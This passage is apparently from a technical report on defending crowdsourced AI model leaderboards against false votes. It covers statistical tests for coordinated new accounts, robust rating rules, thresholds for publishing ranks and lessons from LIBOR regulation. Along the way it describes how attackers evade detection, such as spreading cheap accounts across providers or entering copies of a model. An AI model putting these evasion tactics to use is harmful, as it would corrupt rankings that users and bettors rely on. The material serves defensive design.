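Unlike a trade, a vote has no second party who could collude with the voter. The site chooses the two models, and neither model is a participant. A vote also has no amount and transfers nothing between accounts, so votes can't form a loop of transfers.

| In the earlier research | On a ranking site | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, like or star | Vote | Yes |
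| Token, page or project | Model, and whether the vote helps or hurts it | Yes |
| Time of the trade or like | Time of the vote | Yes |
| Age of the account | Age of the account | Yes |
| Money from a common source | Shared device, network address or batch of phone numbers | Yes, with private data |
| Trading partner | None | No |
| Size of the trade | None | No |
| Closed loop or closed position | None | No |

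The tests of digits and round amounts therefore have nothing to measure. Cong's method of estimating the fake share can still work because it only needs a trusted group for comparison. Suppose long-standing voters prefer a model in 50% of its battles and new accounts prefer it in 60%. If a share f of the new accounts' votes are false and always favour the model, then f + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.6, so f is 20%. This estimates how many votes are false without identifying who cast them. But new accounts with honestly different tastes would produce the same gap.

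The loop search does not carry over to votes. Sirolly's method could keep its averaging step if accounts that share a device or network address replaced trading partners. Each account would start with a score for how unusual its votes are, and the score would rise if the accounts connected to it were unusual too. None of these studies tried this on votes. A shared address is weaker evidence than a transfer of money because many honest people may use the same one.

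Lockstep detection looks like the best match, but ranking sites differ from Facebook in two ways that limit it. It requires accounts to share several targets, while a campaign on a ranking site may have only one. Beutel's team could also assume that attackers reuse their accounts, because Facebook makes accounts hard to obtain. Where accounts are easy to obtain, an attacker can use each one once and abandon it. Lockstep detection is more useful against someone who keeps accounts to influence the ranking again the next month.

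Agreement between voters is also more common on a ranking site than on Facebook. Facebook has many millions of pages, so 20 strangers are very unlikely to like the same five in the same weeks. In a ranking of 23 models, any 20 active voters will have supported several of the same models within days. An operator therefore has to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Testing one week's new accounts

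Suppose a ranking has 23 models, about the size of Arena's search table in March 2026. At the end of a week, the operator sorts that week's new accounts into 40 groups by internet provider. For each group and each model, the operator counts the accounts that voted in a battle with that model, using only the first such vote from each account and leaving out ties. This gives 40 × 23 = 920 sets to test.

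Suppose a set contains n accounts, and k of them voted for the model. If each would honestly do so with probability q, the chance of at least k such votes is

p = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i accounts from n. With 20 accounts and q = 0.5, at least 18 votes for the model have a chance of (190 + 20 + 1)/2^20, or about 1 in 5,000.

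That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search covers many sets of accounts. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying p by the number of sets. The product is the number of such results to expect by chance, and the chance of finding at least one is no higher than that.

| Votes for the model | Chance in one set | Expected among 920 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more of 20 | 2.1% | 19 |
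| 17 or more | 0.13% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 0.02% | 0.19 |
| 19 or more | 0.002% | 0.018 |
| All 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0009 |

A set with 18 votes for one model is therefore weak evidence, because such a set would appear in about one week in five without any cheating. A set with 19 is much stronger evidence, though a site that runs the test every week should still expect one by chance about once a year. Also looking for groups that vote against a model doubles the number of sets and all the figures in the last column.

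The result also depends on q, which the operator can estimate from established accounts' votes on the same pairs. If a model wins 64% of its battles, the chance that it gets 20 votes out of 20 is about 1 in 7,500. Multiplying that by 920 gives 0.12, so even a unanimous group would not be convincing evidence.

The operator must define the groups without looking at the votes. Anyone who searches 1,000 new accounts for 20 that favoured the same model will find them, even if the accounts did not coordinate. There are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 accounts from 1,000, and no result could remain statistically significant after a correction for that many sets. Sign-up time, internet provider, device and type of login are suitable ways to group accounts, provided the operator chooses them in advance and includes every grouping tried in the correction.

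An attacker who spreads 43 accounts over 40 providers leaves about one in each group, and the test finds nothing. The operator can instead treat all the week's new accounts as one group, which leaves only 23 sets to test. If 60 honest newcomers also vote on the model and split evenly, the model wins 73 of 103 votes, and the corrected chance is well under 0.1%. With 200 honest newcomers, it wins 143 of 243, and the corrected chance is about 8%. The operator of a small site therefore has a better chance of noticing the attack, although a small site is also easier to manipulate.

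### Fans who arrive after a launch

A low probability rules out chance but does not prove cheating, because the calculation assumes that new accounts vote independently and have the same tastes as everyone else. When a developer announces a model and mentions the ranking, hundreds of people may open accounts within hours. Many will come from the same country, speak the same language and try the kinds of prompts they saw in the announcement.

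If these newcomers honestly prefer the new model 70% of the time, the chance that at least 18 of 20 vote for it rises from 0.02% to 3.5%. Across 40 internet providers, the operator should then expect one or two such groups for that model even without any manipulation.

Differences between languages can have the same effect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that drop may be due to chance. Still, a group of new accounts from one country should be compared with earlier voters in the same language, or at least with other newcomers from the same week.

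The random choice of models offers a better way to tell fans from target-only voters. Fans may prefer a model's answers, but they can't choose which models the site shows them. If the site draws evenly from 23 models, each appears in 8.7% of battles. Among 20 new accounts that have cast one vote each, about two votes should involve any given model. If 12 do, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 80 million, or 1 in 90,000 after correction for 920 sets. These accounts probably skipped battles until they recognised the model.

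This comparison does not depend on which answers people like. The operator does have to use the model's actual share of battles that week, because sites often show new models more than others. People may also be more willing to vote when an answer is striking, which would raise the model's share of votes a little. Any-pair voters pass the test because they vote in every battle. They are easier to find by checking whether a group repeatedly votes against the same rivals.

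Some fans agree on a forum to vote for their favourite model whenever they recognise it. They are real people with one account each, so checks for shared devices don't detect them. Their votes are still false, and they show the same excess of battles involving one model.

If the evidence remains unclear, the operator can refit the ratings without the suspected group's votes. If no rank changes, they don't urgently need to decide who the voters were.

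### What outsiders can test

Arena's recent public data do not allow most of these tests, because they do not show which votes came from the same person. According to LMSYS, the first release, 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, included the time of each conversation and an anonymous code for each user. The larger public log up to August 2024 has only the address-based codes described in the first section.

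In July 2025, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes with a code for each session instead. A session is one continuous conversation, in which a visitor may vote several times. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session, and nothing connects one session to another, so someone who votes in ten sessions looks like ten people. For this reason, Moondra and colleagues, who used Arena votes with these fields, treated every vote as a separate user.

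Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, but that dataset contains scores and dates, not individual votes. An outsider can use it to spot a sudden jump in a model's score but not to see who caused it.

The votes that Moondra's team used include timestamps, so outsiders can check whether a model won unusually often on certain days or in one language. They can't check account age, shared devices or skipped battles. A burst of wins in the public data could come from sybil accounts, a fan forum or ordinary visitors after a launch, and only Arena has the records to tell which.

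## Choosing a counting rule that limits false votes

No screening finds every false voter, so a site's counting rule should also limit how much the remaining false votes can change the ranking. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit sets no such limit.

### What a rule can limit

Oyarhoseini and colleagues write the fit in a form that shows where a limit could go. The software picks the scores that minimise

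sum over all votes of w × (−log P),

where P is the fitted chance of the verdict and w is the vote's weight. In the ordinary fit, every w is 1. Someone who repeats a vote adds the same term to the sum again, so, as Fleisig and colleagues note, the influence of repeated votes grows roughly in proportion to their number. One account with 100 votes pulls as hard as 100 accounts with one vote each.

A more robust rule lowers some vote weights to cap the total weight from any one source. A cap on each account limits the influence of the busiest users. A cap on each group of similar prompts limits people who flood the site with questions that suit one model, and a cap on each pair of models limits people who cast many votes on two models ranked next to each other.

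The original Chatbot Arena method weighted votes by pair, and Moondra and colleagues use this weighting in their analysis. Each vote's weight is one divided by its pair's share of all votes, so every pair has the same total weight. This is meant to correct for pairs being drawn unevenly, but it also means that extra votes on one pair can change only that pair's result. However, votes on rare pairs count for more. A vote on a pair with 20 votes weighs 50 times as much as a vote on a pair with 1,000, which helps an attacker who wants to change a new model's ranking.

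### Caps per account, and splitting

The simplest cap weights each vote by c/m when an account has cast m votes, more than the limit c. A smoother version weights each vote by 1/(1 + (m − 1)r), the survey formula from the first section, where r is the correlation between one person's votes. An account's total weight then stays below 1/r, which is 20 votes if r is 0.05.

An attacker can avoid any such cap by spreading votes over more accounts. Financial economists have studied the same problem in benchmarks, which are published average prices used to settle other contracts. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) assume that the people whose trades make up the average have a stake in the result. Such a trader may accept a loss on a trade that moves the benchmark, as in the settlement manipulation described earlier.

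The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), a summary by the same two economists, describes the best weights for an administrator who knows only the price and size of each trade. Small trades should get almost no weight, because distorting them costs little. The weight should rise with size and then level off, so a trader with an unusually large stake cannot dominate. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak add that if the administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split their trades, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average. Its weights are proportional to size, so ten small trades count as much as one trade of their combined size, and splitting gains nothing.

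A cap per account corresponds to the flat part of that curve and has the same weakness. Splitting votes across accounts gains nothing only when each account counts in proportion to its votes, as in the ordinary fit. A cap is therefore worth having only if the site makes extra accounts hard to get or can link accounts that belong to one person.

The rest of the theory applies less well to votes. All votes have the same size, and a false vote costs no more to cast than an honest one, so there are no cheap small votes to discount. The nearest equivalent of size is the price of an account. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that when the cost of manipulation depends only on how far each price moves, the best weights are proportional to the marginal cost of moving it. At the phone-verification prices in the section on costs, this weighting would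 count a Japanese account about 62 times as much as a Russian one. The same amount of influence over the ranking would then cost the same to buy in every country, but the ranking would barely reflect what Russian users prefer.

Hernando-Veciana also considers a fixed cost for each manipulated price, however far the price is moved. This case is closer to voting. If only fixed costs matter, the median is the best benchmark, because a few extreme values hardly move it. If both kinds of cost matter and the honest prices are all equal, the best choice is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

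The median of individual votes is of little use because it is the same for a 51 to 49 split as for a 99 to 1 split. An operator could instead sort accounts into nine groups by internet provider, fit ratings separately for each group and publish each model's median rating. If the false accounts all fall into four groups or fewer, the median stays within the range of the honest groups' ratings. But an attacker who spreads false accounts over all nine groups can shift every group's ratings, and with them the median. Each group also has only a ninth of the votes, so this method is a poor choice when votes are few.

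### Two rules applied to the same votes

The three-model example from the first section shows the effect of two of these rules. Suppose 30 honest people each vote once on every pair. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6, which puts A 120 points ahead of B. An attacker then adds 30 false wins for B over A, either from one account or from ten accounts with three votes each.

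One rule caps each account's total weight at three votes, the number each honest person cast. The other gives every pair of models the same total weight.

| False votes | Ordinary fit | Cap of three per account | Equal weight per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A leads by 120 | A leads by 120 | A leads by 120 |
| 30 from one account | B leads by 79 | A leads by 87 | B leads by 50 |
| Three from each of ten accounts | B leads by 79 | B leads by 79 | B leads by 50 |

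C stays last throughout. The cap works well against the single account, whose 30 votes count as three, but has no effect on the ten accounts. Giving each pair equal weight reduces the damage in both cases, but A still loses first place. It takes 17 false votes to put B ahead under that rule, compared with 15 in the ordinary fit.

### Weights for reliable voters

Other methods estimate how reliable each voter is while they fit the ratings. In Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Horvitz proposed in 2013, each voter has a reliability η, and the chance that the voter prefers A to B is

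η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A).

A voter with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = ½ votes at random, and one with η = 0 reverses the odds. Random votes then have no effect on the ratings, and reversed votes count for the opposing model. But someone who promotes a single model may vote normally in every other battle, and one number per voter cannot describe this.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter k an ability θ that multiplies the gap between the two models' scores:

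P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (R(A) − R(B)))).

A voter with a high ability, θ, nearly always picks the higher-rated model, while one with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-rated model. The site estimates all model scores and voter abilities together, then drops voters whose ability is negative or below a chosen threshold.

Reversing every score and every ability leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so the votes alone cannot show whether a ranking or its reverse is correct. When the researchers ran the fit from five random starting points, two runs produced one order and three produced its reverse. They fixed the direction by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most voters are honest.

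The method needs many votes per person. Arena's first data release contains 33,000 conversations from 13,000 network addresses. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes, or 13% of the total. With so few votes, confidence intervals are nearly three times as wide as with the full data, and one false vote from a qualifying account moves a rating about eight times as far.

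In tests, the researchers altered the votes of up to half of the 42 voters by randomising them, reversing them, changing them all to ties or mixing these changes. Changing votes to ties hardly affected any method. For the other changes, am-ELO cut the disagreement with the original ranking to 30% of the level under the standard methods. With a threshold of zero, it scored about 90% at identifying the voters whose votes had been altered, on a measure that combines missed voters and false alarms. The benefit was small on unaltered data, where the chance of correctly telling a win from a loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%.

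A real attacker would try to promote one model, but none of the simulated voters did. Such an attacker could even benefit from am-ELO. A vote's effect on a score is the voter's ability, θ, multiplied by how surprising the vote is, so between two equally rated models, a vote from someone with twice the ability has twice the effect. Someone who follows the published ranking in most battles gets a high θ, so their few false votes count for more than an ordinary visitor's.

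### Guarantees when some pairs are corrupt

The methods described so far have no proof of how much manipulation they can withstand. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) proves such limits, but in terms of the number of corrupt pairs of models rather than false voters. The proofs assume an attacker who knows the true scores and can change, invent or delete all the votes on a pair, while the votes on other pairs remain honest.

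The most dangerous attack changes the results of several pairs so that they agree with one another. Suppose five models have strengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 2 : 3, and the site has compared seven of the ten possible pairs. An attacker can alter the results of the three compared pairs that connect the first two models to the others, so that all seven results fit strengths of 3.5 : 7 : 2 : 2 : 3. The weakest model then ranks second, and nothing in the data contradicts the new ranking.

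Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited honest votes on each honest pair, the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, most of the compared pairs with one model in each group are honest. If the site chooses which pairs to compare at random, this condition holds as long as an attacker corrupts fewer than a quarter of each model's pairs. The limit is a quarter because, when the models are split into equal halves, about half of each model's pairs cross the split, and the attacker would have to corrupt half of those to break the condition.

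The practical method checks loops of models for contradictions. If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and ¼ for C over A, which multiply to 1. If false votes change the odds of A over B to ½, the product falls to ¼, so at least one of the three pairs must be corrupt. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, compares many overlapping loops to find the pairs that best explain the contradictions. The site deletes those pairs and estimates the models' strengths from the rest.

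The proven limit for this method is much lower than a quarter. If every model has met every other, the limit is 1/125 of each model's pairs, or about one pair per model in a table of 129. The proof also ignores deviations that could be due to chance, and its allowance for chance is generous. With 129 models, even a completely reversed pair would fall within this allowance unless the pair had at least 7,800 votes. The 1.67 million votes in Huang's record average about 200 per pair. In experiments with 50 items, the method did much better than the proof guarantees, and its error stayed flat until the share of corrupt pairs became large.

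The main difficulty for a ranking site is that an attacker can add false votes to any pair of models. If 43 false wins for one model are spread at random over its 128 possible opponents, they affect about 37 of its pairs, or 29%. That is more than a quarter, yet each pair changes too little for the loops to reveal it.

### Guarantees when some voters are malicious

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, make the more realistic assumption that any pair may have both honest and malicious voters. The malicious ones know the true scores, the honest votes and the counting rule, and they may work together. For each model, the method works as follows:

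1. Choose k voters at random and ask each of them to compare the model with the same set of d opponents.
2. Go through every way of marking each opponent plus or minus. For each pattern, add up every voter's results, counting them as positive or negative according to the marks.
3. Find the median total and mark voters who are far from it.
4. If a pattern marks more voters than chance would explain, remove those voters.

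The site then ranks the models with Rank-Centrality, an existing method that simulates a random walk between models and scores each model by how often the walk visits it. Checking every pattern catches groups that vote together for or against any set of opponents. But 20 opponents already give about a million patterns, so checking them all takes a long time. A faster version divides the opponents into smaller sets.

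The method works for any share of malicious voters below one half, and no method can work at one half or more. Suppose half the voters follow one ranking and half follow another. The votes look the same whichever half is honest, so no rule can reliably pick the right ranking.

The proof requires many more voters as the malicious share approaches one half. For a malicious share of (1 − ε)/2, it needs the number of voters, k, to be at least 18d/ε², where d is the number of opponents per model. With 50 opponents per model, a malicious share of 10% requires about 1,400 voters, and a share of 40% requires 22,500. The proof's thresholds are also so conservative that the faster version would not remove any voters unless it ranked more than 10^21 items.

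Datar and colleagues therefore used lower thresholds in their experiments. The faster version did worst when the malicious voters all followed one random order. Even then, with 200 items and 100 voters per pair, it had about half the error of plain Rank-Centrality. When about 30% of voters reversed the true order, plain Rank-Centrality's ranking was close to random.

An open site cannot easily use this method, because visitors bring their own prompts and cast a few votes each. A recruited panel could, since its operator can assign the same comparisons to everyone. The guarantee also depends on the number of false accounts, however few people control them. In a category with 300 honest voters, an attacker could reach the limit with 300 false accounts at $0.26 each, a total of $78.

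| Rule | False votes or voters it tolerates | Effect of sybil accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per account | No fixed share, but each account's influence is bounded | One vote per account avoids the cap |
| Crowd-BT and am-ELO | am-ELO tested with up to half of voters altered | Accounts that mostly copy the ranking gain weight |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Under a quarter of each model's pairs in theory, at most 1/125 for the practical method | Accounts don't matter, but votes spread over many pairs defeat it |
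| Datar and colleagues | Under half of voters | Fails once false accounts match honest ones |

### Harmonic weighting against copied models

Limits on voters don't stop a developer from manipulating the ranking by entering copies of a helpful model. This tactic works because the standard fit behaves like a Borda count. To counter it, Fleisig and colleagues adapt a variant of the Borda count that gives 1/r points to the candidate a voter ranks in place r. The Pacific state of Nauru uses this variant in elections, and political scientists have found strategic voting and nomination far less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary count.

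The adapted rule first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by

(1 − β) + β/r

and runs the usual fit. At β = 0 nothing changes. At β = 0.75, wins by the first-placed model keep their full weight, wins by the second count 0.625 and wins by the tenth count 0.325.

This helps in the example from the section on entries and prompts. B beat A 55 to 45, but adding C, which lost 100 to 0 to A and 55 to 45 to B, put A 92 points ahead. B still beats both rivals head to head, so it keeps the highest weight. At β = 0.75, B leads by 23 points even with C included.

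Fleisig's team repeated the test in which each model gained from up to ten copies of the most helpful model:

| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Kendall's tau measures agreement with the standard ranking as the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. The researchers prefer β = 0.75, where the largest gain falls from 15 places to 8. The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the rule limits extreme jumps but doesn't make small ones harder. Tau at this setting is 0.946, which means that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs among the 55 models change order even without manipulation. At β = 0.5, the average gain is lower and only about 19 pairs change order, so an operator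 who is less concerned about the largest gain might prefer that setting.

The team did not test the rule against false votes, and the rule could make first place easier to attack. When votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, multiplying a model's wins by a weight multiplies its fitted strength by the same weight. At β = 0.75, being first rather than second in the head-to-head count therefore adds 82 points. If two nearly equal models each beat all the others, their record against each other decides which one gets those points. Two false votes are enough to reverse a record of 51 to 50, which shifts the gap between the models by about 163 points.

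### Limiting the weight of similar prompts

To counter prompts chosen to suit one model, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then change only the result for Hungarian. In the earlier example, A won 48% of its battles against B in most languages but 70% in one language that made up 2% of prompts. Under this method, adding prompts in that language would not help A.

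Equal weights, however, can distort the ranking even without an attack. With two groups, the language with 2% of prompts would get half the total weight, and A would win 59% overall. Equal weights also give attackers a reason to target small groups. If ten languages share 100,000 votes and the smallest has 500, each vote in it counts 20 times as much as the average vote. An operator can avoid both problems by fixing each group's weight at its share of prompts over a long earlier period. A would then stay at 48.4%, and a vote in a small language would count about as much as any other. The operator would need to update the weights occasionally, because the mix of languages among honest voters also changes.

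Grouping works only for categories the operator has thought of, so Fleisig and colleagues also outline a fit that needs no fixed groups. It replaces each model's strength in a battle with a sum over all similar prompts and answers in the data, giving closer matches more weight. They expect repeated votes on similar prompts to have less and less effect, but have not tested this.

A simple case suggests that the effect may be weaker than hoped. Suppose the only data near a prompt are n copies of a win for A over B, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models have equal ratings, each copy has a third of the influence on those ratings that it would have in the ordinary fit. But n cancels out of the formula for the chance of winning, so 100 copies still have 100 times the influence of one. Any reduction for repetition would have to come from nearby votes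 on other models. The method also requires measuring the similarity of a very large number of prompts and answers.

### What honest minorities lose

The rules that judge voters or pairs assume that honest people share one set of preferences and differ only by chance. Moondra and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold in their 89,000 Arena votes. A single ranking fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of them. Five rankings chosen to suit different groups predicted over 96% of votes to a standard that the single ranking met for 21%. The researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, which makes the results for smaller groups look better than they are. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the overall ranking seems to be consistent disagreement between speakers of different languages.

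A reliability weight would treat many of these people as bad voters. If speakers of one language mostly prefer models that rank low overall, am-ELO gives them abilities near or below zero and may remove them. This can change the ranking as much as an attack would. Suppose A beats B by 52 to 48 among 90% of voters, and B beats A by 70 to 30 among the other 10%. B wins 50.2% of all votes and ranks first. If the site halves the minority's weight, B's share drops to 49.2% and A ranks first, even though nobody cast a false vote.

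The rules differ in how much of this damage they do. A cap on votes per account applies regardless of what people vote for, so it affects a minority only if its members vote unusually often. Datar and colleagues' filter removes people only when enough of them deviate together to affect the ranking, so it spares isolated voters with unusual preferences but not a sizeable minority. Estimating voters' reliability separately for each language would protect that language's speakers, but it has the same shortage of votes as screening by language.

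An operator can compute the ranking from the same votes with and without a robust rule. If first place changes, the accounts whose votes the rule gave less weight are the ones to examine, starting with their languages and the subjects of their prompts.

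## Setting the conditions for publishing a rank

A counting rule turns votes into ratings, but the operator still has to decide whether the votes justify publishing a ranking. If the operator states the conditions in advance, outsiders can check whether each published rank meets them.

Arena tells visitors that "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." Additional honest votes reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce the error from false votes if the share of false votes stays the same.

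### The false-share rule

Suppose a model wins half its battles among honest voters, and a share e of all its battles are false wins. Its share of wins becomes (1 − e)/2 + e, or (1 + e)/2, so its odds of winning rise from 1 to (1 + e)/(1 − e). On the rating scale, this gives

rating error = 400 × log10((1 + e)/(1 − e)) ≈ 347 × e.

If false wins make up 2% of a model's battles, its rating is off by about 7 points, whether it has 3,000 battles or 300,000. But an attacker needs only 60 false wins to reach 2% of 3,000 battles, compared with 6,000 for 300,000.

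The 95% interval for sampling error is ±681/√n points after n battles, which narrows to ±7 points at about 9,600 battles. Until then, collecting more votes improves a rating most. After that, an operator who can't rule out 2% false wins gains more from better screening.

A rank depends on the gap between two models. If a share e of the leader's battles are false wins and the same share of its rival's are false losses, the lead is too large by 694 × e points, or about 14 points at 2%. A site should therefore rank A above B only if

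A's lead > 681 × √(1/n(A) + 1/n(B)) + 694 × e,

where n(A) and n(B) are the two models' battles. Otherwise, the models are tied. The first term covers sampling error. If the fit gives intervals of ±a and ±b, an operator should use √(a² + b²) instead.

If a fraction e of the votes is false, no number of votes can establish a lead smaller than 694 × e points. Establishing a lead of 5 points requires that fewer than 0.72% of votes be false, and a lead of 1 point requires fewer than 0.14%.

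### Applying the rule to a thin category

Take a category in which the top two models have 3,000 battles each and are 5 points apart.

| False share (e) | Lead needed with 3,000 battles each (points) | Battles per model needed to establish a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 37,000 |
| 0.5% | 21 | 400,000 |
| 1% | 25 | No number is enough |
| 2% | 31 | No number is enough |

The site could not publish this order even if every vote were honest. It should list the two models as tied and show their ratings with intervals. If 2% of votes were false, the lead needed to publish an order would be nearly as large as the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in Arena's text table.

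Real models with this many votes have similarly uncertain ranks. In a version of the text table that leaves out ties, Arena gives a model with 2,974 votes an interval of ±13 points. It ranks 24th, with a rank spread from 9 to 48.

A category can have far fewer votes than this. In December 2025, Arena listed a category whose top two models had 326 and 317 votes, with intervals of about ±34 points. Most of the models just below them had far more votes. Models with few votes are more likely to reach the top by luck, so a site that ranks by score alone tends to put its least certain results first.

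### Applying it to the top of Arena's text table

The version of the text table dated 22 November 2026 doesn't show votes for each model. A version from around the middle of that month does. Arena gives these figures for the first eight places:

| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
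| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3 to 14 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3 to 14 |

The leader is 4 points ahead of second place, but sampling error alone requires a lead of 11 points. The two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are therefore tied. The number of models that share first place depends on the false share the site allows for:

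| False share (e) | Models sharing first place |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 2% | 7 |

Some of these results are close, so rounding in the published scores could add or remove a model. At 1%, the site could still say that both Google models are ahead of every Anthropic model.

By 22 November the lead had grown to 7 points. If new votes had narrowed the leader's interval to ±5, the rule would still require a lead of slightly more than 7 points, even without an allowance for false votes.

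The votes better supported the claim that Google had the best model. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Meta's model was large enough to hold even if up to about 0.5% of the votes were false. The votes could therefore support settling a Polymarket contract that names a company, but not a Kalshi contract that names a single model.

### Minimum voters and a minimum margin

The interval should reflect the number of people who voted. Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling its data, and has since used a formula that gives nearly the same results. An operator can instead resample voters, keeping or dropping all of a person's votes together. In the first section's example, where 30 people cast 3,000 votes, this gives an interval of about ±30 points rather than ±12.

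A site can publish the number of distinct voters for each model and the largest number of votes from one account. It should not rank one model above another if a single account has cast more votes on the two than the margin in votes between them. In the category with few votes, 22 false wins for the second model over the first would tie them, so one active visitor could decide the result.

The minimum margin, in votes, is the attacker's potential gain divided by the cost of each counted vote. The bettor in the second section could spend up to $12,500, and with the combined defences in the section on costs, each false vote on a new model costs about $4. The margin must then be about 3,000 votes. A 7-point lead provides that margin only when each model has about 150,000 battles. If filters discard nine in ten false votes, a margin of 300 votes and about 15,000 battles per model are enough.

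A ranking is harder to manipulate when models share a rank unless the votes clearly separate them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that clearly separating two models takes many more false votes than reversing their order.

### Waiting periods and late changes

A new model should get a rank only once it has enough votes cast after its release. A waiting period of a set number of days is also useful because it gives the operator time to look for groups of accounts that vote together. An attacker can supply votes quickly, so a minimum number of votes alone doesn't guarantee that time.

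Gemini 4 Argon entered Arena's text table on 30 September 2026 and had 20,779 votes by around mid-November, or at most about 460 a day. At that rate, a model takes about a week to collect 3,000 votes and about three weeks to collect 9,600. In the meantime, the site can show a score without a rank. Readers lose some early information but can still see roughly how good the model is.

Late changes to the table matter most when people have bet on it. Argon entered on the last day of a month, when prediction markets normally check the ranking. According to Arena's changelog, models entered the text table on the last day of five of the ten months from December 2025 to September 2026. Nothing suggests that bets influenced the timing, but anyone who knew of a planned entry had valuable information.

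A ranking site could publish a separate monthly ranking for settling bets and leave its live table unchanged. For example, it could stop counting votes a week before the end of the month, exclude models added after that cutoff, and use the week to screen the votes. Betting sites would have to name this ranking in their contracts.

### Records of removed votes and outside tests

Each month, a site can publish how many votes each model received, how many votes each filter removed, and how the removals changed the ratings. It can do this without revealing which accounts it caught or the exact thresholds it used. Publishing the totals after a delay also avoids giving attackers quick feedback.

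In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four tables using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't give the reason or the number of votes dropped. There may have been a good technical reason, but outsiders can't tell whether the site would treat another model the same way.

An operator can't observe what share of a model's votes are false but can estimate it. In the section on groups of accounts, a comparison between new and established voters suggested that 20% of the new accounts' votes were false. If new accounts cast a tenth of a model's votes, the estimated false share is 2%. Honest differences in taste could explain some of that, so the estimate is more useful as a cautious allowance than as proof of cheating.

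Planted votes test the filters more directly. With the operator's agreement, an outside team casts one false vote from each of 100 accounts, and the operator keeps a list of these votes so it can remove them before publishing any ratings. The staff who run the filters do not see the list. If 20 of the votes get past the filters, the estimated pass rate for such votes is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%. At that rate, if an attacker submitted votes equal to 5% of a model's battles, the false votes that got through would equal about 1% of its battles. The result applies only to attacks like the one tested, so the team should also test votes cast by paid voters and fans.

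### What securities regulators ask of thin benchmarks

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with LIBOR, an average of the interest rates at which large London banks reported they could borrow from one another. Some of the banks could gain or lose money depending on the rate they helped set. Between June 2012 and February 2013, American and British regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total over attempts to manipulate LIBOR and similar rates.

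Mondaq's *IOSCO Consultation Report on Financial Benchmarks* describes a British review of LIBOR that recommended supporting the banks' reports with actual transactions, regulating the process by law and finding a new administrator. Making false statements to influence LIBOR became a specific crime in Britain in April 2013. The exchange company NYSE Euronext won the tender to replace the British Bankers' Association as administrator, according to UNSW's *IOSCO publishes Principles for Financial Benchmarks*.

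IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, extended this approach to other benchmarks in its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* in July 2013. The 19 principles are voluntary, and most IOSCO members did not regulate benchmark administrators at the time. IOSCO asked administrators to report within a year how far they complied and to explain any departures.

IOSCO's principle on data sufficiency requires a benchmark to be based on an active market with real trades between independent parties. On a day with little trading, an administrator may use firm offers to buy or sell, or extrapolate from earlier trades. It must publish the order in which it uses these kinds of data and the minimum amount it needs. IOSCO sets no minimum that applies to every benchmark. The administrator should also publish the number and volume of transactions with each figure.

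A ranking site could adopt a similar fallback order. It would rank a category using only that category's votes if they met the conditions. If they did not, it could add votes from a closely related category and label the result, or publish no ranking. It should choose the related category in advance so that it can't pick whichever one gives the result it prefers.

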